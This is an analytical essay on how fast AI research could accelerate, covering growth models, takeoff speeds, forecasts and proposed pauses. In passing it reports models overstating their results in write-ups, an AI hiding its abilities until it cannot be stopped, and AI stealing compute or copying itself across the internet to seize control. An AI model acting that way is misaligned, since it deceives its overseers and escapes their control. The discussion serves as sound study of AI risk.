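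Companies may not need many large experiments. If the results of an experiment a thousandth of the size carry over to the largest models, a company can run 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one large one. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, though such experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models. A fixed gain like this speeds up research, but AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to remove the limit that compute places on experiments.

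AI reached its present doubling time despite whatever limits the need for experiments already imposes. A shortage of experiments is therefore a reason to doubt that the doubling time will fall much further, but a weaker reason to expect it to become 59 times as long.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Tasks that AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research, no matter how many copies of it run. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, research would be at most ten times as fast.

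Inventing new methods may be one of the tasks that holds AI back. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

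In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. AI can therefore carry out experiments well and still fail to produce research that experts accept.

Three research problems are too few to show how common such failures are, and AI has done better elsewhere. Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. They also cite an automated system that produced a paper, from idea to final text, that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

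The tasks that AI can't do would eventually stop it from speeding up research if they stayed the same, but they might not if their number kept shrinking fast enough.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli used a model to work out how fast is fast enough. In it, AI improves in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

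A software intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster and faster, but people still take as long as ever over theirs. If only capability improves, the same limited AI workforce must cover more tasks.

For each, Tadepalli calculates a return similar to r, which has to be above 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff:

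0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both are continuous yearly rates, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. At this return, doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress at a steady pace.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. The longer the tasks AI can complete, the larger the share of research it can do. Judging by how human working time is spread across METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon hands AI about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The capability return is

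(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45

Here 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon, which doubles every 131 days, and 0.458 is the share of that growth that comes from software rather than computing power. The 1.31 measures how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, and 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Using METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the return to about 4.1.

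Both estimated returns are above 1, but their 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. Only efficiency improved too slowly in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which is too weak to support a precise probability.

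Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but occurred 85 percent of the time in the fifth with the fastest. The simulations use four estimates of this growth, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If that is typical, a shortage of chips would slow software progress as well.

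In the model's central result, the return is so close to 1 that AI's doubling time would hardly change for many doublings once AI did nearly all the research, and AI would keep pulling ahead. If no work were duplicated, a return of 1.07 would make each doubling of efficiency take about 96 percent as long as the last. At 0.99, the middle of the simulated values for the lower of the two returns, each would take about 1 percent longer than the last.

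The model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether a shortage of it would slow progress. It also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it doesn't fit a world in which AI does all of it. If AI became better than any person at choosing what to study, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency on that task. The data are also limited, since only 15 of the timed tasks behind the figure of 1.31 took people more than four hours, and the growth rates for staff and efficiency cover different years.

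### Training time and data

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not necessarily make it faster. This limits how quickly one generation of AI can help build the next. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could get around this limit by improving a model after its main training run or by making training more efficient, but they found no direct evidence of how far either can go.

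Slow training can prevent AI's doubling time from shrinking towards zero, but it would not let people keep up. The human research workforce doubles every 17.7 years. With three-month generations, AI's doubling time would be that long only if each generation improved on the last by 1 percent.

A shortage of data could slow AI more in some fields than in others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text and other material online is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have addressed these problems by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. The same approach suits AI research, since an AI can change some code, run it and measure the result. In biology, an AI might have to wait for slow and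 expensive experiments.

A commenter on the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Thorstad's work argued that a shortage of data is not an independent bottleneck, because companies can develop methods that learn from less data or use computing power to generate more. Generating data helps only where the results are good enough, and the commenter accepted that they might not be. AI could therefore far surpass people in programming while a shortage of data held it back in other fields. Its total research effort would depend on how much research falls in the fields where data are limiting.

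### Power, chips and ceilings on ability

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow by another factor of 10,000 before electricity and other resources limit them. They report growth of 4.5 times a year, and at that rate this would take about six years. Chip production, data and delays in sending signals between chips could also limit growth.

They include these limits in a scenario for the next decade in which AI does not speed up its own development. Algorithmic efficiency rises 1,000-fold, and the computing power for running AI rises 10,000-fold. AI research effort still grows about 100-billion-fold in ten years, doubling every 3.3 months instead of every 2.6. Most of the slowdown would come after that decade, when progress could rely only on better software and whatever chips and power stations companies could still add.

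Even without a shortage of resources, AI must eventually approach some ceiling. Ord lists six kinds:

- Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence, and expanding beyond the solar system would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
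- The best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power.
- Training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words.
- The first systems to improve themselves may have flaws that stop them before they reach any of these limits.

The doubling-time argument depends on whether the lowest ceiling on AI's growth is above humanity's total research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI has a lot of room to grow. They cite a 2021 estimate by Cotra that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10^24 operations, and suppose that a human-level AI would need 10^29 operations of training. Such an AI would need 100,000 times as many operations as a person, so its learning efficiency could double more than 16 times before it matched the brain's.

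That estimate depends on how much training human-level AI needs. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that human-level AI could need far fewer than 10^29 operations. If an AI reached human level with 10^26, the gap would be only a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings. However, the brain is unlikely to be the upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it cannot reuse the same connection strengths in many places, as artificial networks do, and that it learns from far less data than would be ideal for a network of its size.

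The forum post *Why AI may not foom* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its example is an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined, arriving in 2080 after 80 years of research. The AI adds one more year's worth of research each year, so its software improves by only 1/80, or about 1.3 percent, in the first year and takes around 58 years to double in quality. The number of human researchers doubles in less than a third of that time.

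The calculation assumes that 80 years of research make software twice as good as 40 years do. Measured software efficiency has grown far faster. Human researchers have been doubling it every five to eight months, so an AI that equalled them would start at that pace.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) draws on several of these obstacles to argue against the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow.

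The first objection is that rapid growth often levels off, so such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and forecasters expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's second objection is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder. The third and fourth objections are that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process and that growth eventually runs into physical limits. Transistors, for instance, are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

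The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also finds the case for rapid growth weak. Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in ability can make a huge difference to what someone designs, and compared the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made.

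Bostrom offered a model in which AI's intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumes that improvements get easier as AI gets smarter. Bostrom based this assumption on computers having kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort, but chip research needed 18 times as much effort by 2014 as in 1971.

These criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom are convincing, but newer arguments for an explosion do not rely on the same assumptions. In a reply to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI pointed out that growth can accelerate even when ideas get much harder to find. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive in the paper, but had asked for a strong argument that growth would overcome them. Sevilla then cited standard growth models, which predict accelerating growth if AI can replace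 most human work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that the paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one.

The estimates of r above 1 are the best candidate for the strong argument Thorstad asked for because they concern AI research itself, but they too come from a limited period. Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible" in the working paper and "undersupported" in the published version (Thorstad, 2024).

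The objection about intelligence and resources is weaker than it looks. Thorstad supports it with evidence that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, but Elo ratings are logarithmic, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in playing strength. The objection also barely applies to a measure that counts researchers, since twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI.

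Thorstad's case is therefore much stronger against an intelligence explosion than against the doubling-time argument, which does not need growth to accelerate. Thorstad remarks that even if AI's intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, which is too slow for an explosion. But AI research effort that started at 1 percent of the human total and doubled every two years would reach parity in 15 years and then keep pulling ahead. Preventing that would take far stronger constraints than preventing an explosion.

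### Deliberate slowing

People could also choose to slow AI down. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) reports that Chalmers listed disinclination, active prevention and disasters among the possible obstacles to a singularity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would gain only about 7 percent in those 11 days. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its containment, but it can have had only a small effect on the long-run trend.

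A delay that recurs with every generation would slow AI's growth more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If AI research effort doubles with each generation and a generation now takes 3.6 months, the wait would lengthen the doubling time to between 5.6 and 6.6 months. Starting from 1 percent of human effort, AI would then reach parity in between three and four years instead of two.

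The same wait would have a larger effect if AI had already made research much faster. If a generation would otherwise take one month, a wait of two or three months would make it take three or four times as long. Developers could partly offset this by making larger improvements in each generation.

Ord mentions other possible restrictions, including a limit on how much AI's abilities may increase in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency, because it is the closest to failing of the conditions for an explosion. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would rule out an explosion in the model. But regulators would have to measure efficiency, and researchers' estimates of its growth range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

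Such a limit would stop AI's growth from accelerating, but AI could still double every few months. Regulators would have to stretch each doubling to almost 18 years, or halt progress before parity and never let it resume, to keep AI research effort from growing faster than the human research workforce. Amodei opposes a general pause. If only some companies stopped, the others could continue at their current pace.

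## How doubling times translate into a hard or a soft takeoff

AI research effort would pull ahead of people's at any doubling time shorter than 17.7 years. A hard takeoff, which classically lasts minutes to days, needs much shorter doublings. The length of a takeoff is the number of doublings between two levels multiplied by their average duration:

length of takeoff = log2(final level / starting level) × average doubling time

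Suppose a takeoff begins when AI supplies a tenth as much research effort as people do and ends when it supplies ten times as much. That is a 100-fold rise, or 6.64 doublings.

| Average doubling time | Length of takeoff | Bostrom's category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 week | Fast |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | Moderate |
| 3.6 months | 2 years | Moderate |
| 7 months | 3.9 years | Moderate |
| 3 years | 20 years | Slow |

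If AI research effort doubles as quickly as METR's time horizon, which used to double about every seven months and has recently doubled every 3.6 months, the takeoff lasts between two and four years. For the takeoff to last only a week, the doubling time would have to be about 100 times shorter than 3.6 months.

The table treats human effort as fixed. If that effort grew 4 percent a year, the two-year takeoff would take less than two weeks longer and the 20-year one about four years longer. The choice of levels matters more, since every length in the table would double if the takeoff ended at 1,000 times human effort instead of ten times.

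A takeoff is shorter if each doubling takes less time than the last. In Chan and colleagues' example of AI that does all AI research, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Seven doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^7) / (1 − 0.76) = about 16 months

instead of 31 and a half. That is still far from a week. The doublings in this example shrink to a day only after about 18 of them, when AI software is already 260,000 times better than at the start. A hard takeoff would need much stronger feedback, a sudden jump in ability, or research that is already extremely fast when AI reaches human level.

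### The case for a hard takeoff

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the feedback could be strong enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much extra ability an AI would gain by using its existing ability to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with a nuclear reactor.

In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the same k would have doubled the number every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. This example shows that growth depends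 on how long each round takes as well as on how much it returns, though Yudkowsky does not claim that AI resembles uranium.

He describes three possibilities for AI:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For example, an AI's gains might rise only with the logarithm of the work it does. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would then yield 6.91 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would raise the yield by less than 0.01.
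- If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the world economy's intellectual work.
- If k is well above 1 and each round is short, the first AI to reach this point quickly becomes far more intelligent. It might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal access to more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the last possibility is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more natural selection. He admits that this is a great simplification. He also argues that past economic growth is a poor guide, because people could never use scientific advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

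*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he asks why anyone would expect them to need another 18 months to double the power of computer chips. If thinking were the only input, they would need 47 seconds. The essay acknowledges that there are other inputs, and at such speeds the time needed to build and test things would determine how quickly chips improved.

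Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* puts the case as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, summarises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise when human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise faster after "crossover", the point beyond which the AI makes most of the effort to improve itself. He thought recalcitrance might fall at about the same time. One last insight might make many existing pieces work together, an AI that could read might quickly absorb the internet, and a project could buy far more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

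If optimization power rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. The doublings get shorter only if recalcitrance falls or optimization power grows faster than intelligence. In the research-feedback equation, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work.

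The reading group's notes lay out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and find that it depends on assumptions missing from the chapter: the ratio must stay high until crossover, a high ratio must produce either explosive growth or a crossover soon afterwards, and recalcitrance must not rise much between crossover and superintelligence. The notes treat the second assumption as the most controversial, because a project can improve quickly for years while outsiders still do most of the work that improves it.

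In their example, if Google made searching 10 percent faster and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, the staff would save 0.05 percent of their time. The next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, so there would be hardly any feedback. AI research has moved well beyond this, since Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026. By that estimate, though, AI research has not reached crossover.

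More money does not reliably speed up technological progress either. Funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, but the notes show surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of progress in the field.

Some of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance have also weakened. A commenter in the reading group asked why an AI that could read at great speed would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Developers have trained language models on much of the public web, using very large numbers of chips, well before those models could do research alone. So AI has already made much of the sudden gain that Bostrom thought it might make after reaching human level.

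Another participant drew the opposite lesson, arguing that an AI might surpass people in speed and memory first and match the quality of their reasoning last. It would then be superhuman overall as soon as it became human-level, with no takeoff in between. This fits current AI fairly well, but the takeoff looks short mainly because it is measured only from when the AI's reasoning reaches human level.

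### The case for a soft takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected AI to transform the world more the way the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did, through many inventions that build on one another. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson forecast in 1998 that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. That is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's view, since an economy that doubled every month would grow 100-fold in less than seven months.

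Hanson mainly disagreed with the idea that one project could race ahead of everyone else. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Hanson's recollection that, in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In Hanson's view, most of the performance of large systems comes from getting many details right. To be much better at learning, a project would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology, adds that knowledge is increasingly specialised, so a group that wants to lead in every field has to hire experts in all of them and can't stay small.

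Tomasik finds an argument by J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, among the more convincing. Hall argues that to dominate the world by improving itself, an AI would have to outgrow the whole world economy, with its billions of people, natural resources and factories. He thinks it would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed, as people and companies do.

Under the parity formula, the time a project needs to catch up with the rest of the world depends heavily on how much faster it grows. Suppose a project has a thousandth of the research effort of the rest of the world, which also uses AI and doubles its effort every 3.6 months. The project would need about 30 years to catch up if its growth rate were 10 percent higher than the rest of the world's, and three years if its rate were twice as high.

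Hall's argument is weaker if one company automates AI research well before the others. If that company's doubling time fell to two weeks while everyone else's stayed at 3.6 months, the same project would catch up in a little over five months. Tomasik also points out that an AI could copy itself across the internet, perhaps by becoming a product that many people want to install, and might then seize control without improving itself quickly.

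In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano bases his argument for a soft takeoff on incentives. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would still be extremely valuable. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that would radically transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. For the same reason, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it.

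### Whether weaker systems come first, and whether they matter

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have some precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a reaction an hour before it succeeded, but it was still useless as a power source.

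He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. A reactor with a k of 0.999 and one with a k of 1.001 are almost identical in design but behave completely differently. AI that is mediocre at improving itself might therefore precede AI that is great at it by only a month, or even an hour.

There is a real threshold at k = 1, but narrowly crossing it would not by itself produce a hard takeoff. With a k of 1.001, a quantity takes 693 generations to double. Neutron generations in a reactor last a tiny fraction of a second, so 693 of them pass quickly. If each generation of AI took three months, doubling would take 173 years. A hard takeoff needs a k far above 1 or very short generations, and today's training runs last for months.

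Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a sudden jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains have similar structures, yet only humans developed science and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or do science, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers do look for such improvements and would probably find them early. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its revenue leaps when it finally hires salespeople, but few companies would miss such an easy gain.

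Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution changes only a limited number of genes at a time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have made a very wide range of abilities possible at once. Nothing rules out a similar change in AI. But this shows only that a jump is possible, not that it is likely, and the essay's author ended up giving the chimpanzee comparison little weight.

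Both sides can find historical cases that support their views. Christiano cites ships, computers and chess programs, which improved steadily, while Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo.

The order of events since 2021 favours Christiano's view. AI that moderately speeds up AI research has arrived before AI that can do all of it. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to mediocre self-improvement. AI companies also earn large revenues from systems that cannot yet replace researchers. None of this refutes Yudkowsky's view of what would happen once AI could sustain its own improvement, because AI has not yet reached that point.

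### Takeoff measured by world output

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts applied an equivalent test to history and found two possible failures, both of which ended by 3000 BC. The less certain one coincides with the start of farming. Output was growing so slowly around 10,000 BC that it would have taken about 45,000 years to double at a constant annual increase, so an earlier doubling within 24,000 years seems unlikely.

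AI Impacts also considered a near miss after AD 1300. Output doubled over the next 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 was a recovery from a fall in output between 1100 and 1300.

Hanson compares AI with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. By this test, the Agricultural Revolution was probably a fast takeoff, on a timescale of thousands of years, and the Industrial Revolution was a slow one. History makes a slow takeoff more likely, but two transitions are too few to show by how much.

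A slow takeoff by this test could still be very quick. If the economy's growth rate rises by a constant factor each year, the takeoff counts as slow as long as that factor is less than about 1.93. World output, which now doubles in about 23 years, could then double within a single year for the first time after little more than five years. Hanson's forecast would count as slow if the shift to faster growth took longer than that.

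AI could also advance gradually and affect output only at the end, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues. A reply to that essay, apparently by Christiano, works out when this would happen if AI simply added to what people produce. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rises from almost nothing to the human level, which, with some growth in human output, also doubles the total. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow. Tripling every year means doubling every 7.6 months, so in this model the takeoff is fast if AI output doubles noticeably faster than that.

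AI revenue has been growing faster than that. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, or doubling about every six months. If this growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031.

The reply gives several reasons why the real takeoff might be slower than this simple addition suggests. People and AI can each make the other more productive, which raises output earlier. Factories and other capital take time to build. Part of AI's growth comes from rapidly rising investment, which cannot keep rising at the same rate. On the other hand, companies might use most of their AI systems to improve AI, which would speed up progress while AI was still a small part of the economy. The reply raises its estimate of the chance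 of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly in cases close to the boundary, and puts the chance of a truly sudden jump below 10 percent.

Yudkowsky rejects world output as a measure. He expects regulations to keep moderately capable AI from changing the economy much, however useful it is. An AI with harmful aims might also hide its abilities until it could no longer be stopped. Output might then stay on trend until AI took over. Political power has shifted before economic growth sped up in the past. For example, European empires controlled most of the Americas by 1700, well before industrialisation. Christiano's test can measure how quickly AI changes the economy, but people could lose control of AI before the test gave any result.

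### Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last

Early forecasts of takeoff relied mostly on arguments like these. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built one of the first detailed quantitative models. It estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do each share of human work, and how much AI would speed up research on software and chips as it improved. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and to become clearly superhuman within about another year.

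According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulated what would happen after AI took over all research at an AI company. They assumed that 30 AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, would replace each person. The company would thus have 900 times as much research labour but no additional computing power. Each doubling of software quality changes the length of the next one:

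next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to research effort, adjusted for research's need for computing power, and p reflects how much less each extra researcher adds when many work at once. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 94 percent as long as the last. In the simulations, r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls as software approaches its limits.

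The starting pace matters at least as much. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months and that full automation would speed this up by a factor of between two and 32, with a median of eight. At the median, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. If the doubling time then stayed constant, AI research effort would grow 100-fold in two and a half months. Even with a 32-fold speedup, which means a doubling every 2.9 days, 100-fold growth would take 19 days.

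Part of the evidence for that speed-up comes from a survey of five AI researchers. They estimated that AI progress as a whole would become two to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of five. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the geometric mean rose to 14. The estimates depend heavily on how the question is framed, and five people are too few to settle how large the speed-up would be.

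The simulations gave the following probabilities. A "year of progress" means the amount of progress made in a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and computing power.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60 percent | About 40 percent |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20 percent | About 10 percent |

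Three years of progress is roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden think that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require a major change in how AI works. Their forecast is much slower than Yudkowsky's range, which extends down to "days or seconds", but faster than sceptics expect. They stress that their results depend heavily on guesses, particularly about how far software can improve. They also assume that nobody pauses to check for safety and that AI labour can partly replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's evidence leaves in doubt.

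The *Takeoff Forecast*, published in April 2025 to support the AI 2027 scenario, instead estimated how long people without AI help would need to get from one milestone to the next, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up in AI research | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human AI researchers | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
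| AI is vastly better than them at AI research | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| AI is much better than the best people at every intellectual task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

In this forecast, AI does 19 years of human work in about four months and another 95 years' worth in about five months. Together these take nine months, which is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's classification. But the forecasters are very uncertain. Their 80 percent interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the date of the last milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

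In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replaced this model with one that gives a slower takeoff. The new model focuses on research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the new one, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if research taste were the only thing improving. Seven doublings would then take nearly 13 times as long as the first, compared with about three times in the old model. Growing computing power and better coding offset some of this slowdown.

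The new model still gives a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results for factors the model leaves out, such as AI improving chip production. He then estimated a 30 percent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three years.

In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) again revised the forecast toward a somewhat slower takeoff. It added the time needed to train new models before software improvements take effect, which the forecasters had not previously counted. One forecaster also gave a 25 percent chance that takeoff must last at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowing.

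Larger surveys of experts have mostly covered when human-level AI will arrive, not how long a takeoff would then last. The AI Futures Project notes that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability.

### How past forecasts have fared

Nobody can score forecasts of takeoff yet, but people have scored forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for most benchmarks were fairly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 percent and AI scored 82.

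Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) examined 18 months of forecasts and found larger errors. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 percent by September.

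The most aggressive forecasts, by contrast, have been too fast. The AI Futures Project judged in mid-2026 that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Together these results suggest that AI's doubling time has been shorter than most people expected, but a little longer than the most aggressive forecasters expected. They are weak evidence about whether there will be a hard takeoff, because that depends on how much the doubling time falls once AI does the research.

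### What the speed changes

A soft takeoff, if nothing stops it, ends with AI as far ahead of people as a hard one does. In the first table of this section, AI supplies ten times as much research effort as people at the end of every takeoff, whether it took a week or 20 years. A slow takeoff gives people more time, but it doesn't help them catch up once AI is ahead, because human research effort would only slightly more than double in 20 years at its present rate of growth.

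The doubling time determines how much people can do before AI matches human research effort. Going from a tenth of human effort to parity takes 3.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that gives people a year, long enough to study weaker systems, notice dangerous behaviour and perhaps pass a law. At Davidson and Houlden's median starting pace of 11.4 days per doubling, they would have 38 days. AI would nearly double during an 11-day pause, the length of OpenAI's in autumn 2026. A regulator that took two weeks to respond would be dealing with a system more than twice as capable, by this measure, as the one that caused the alarm.

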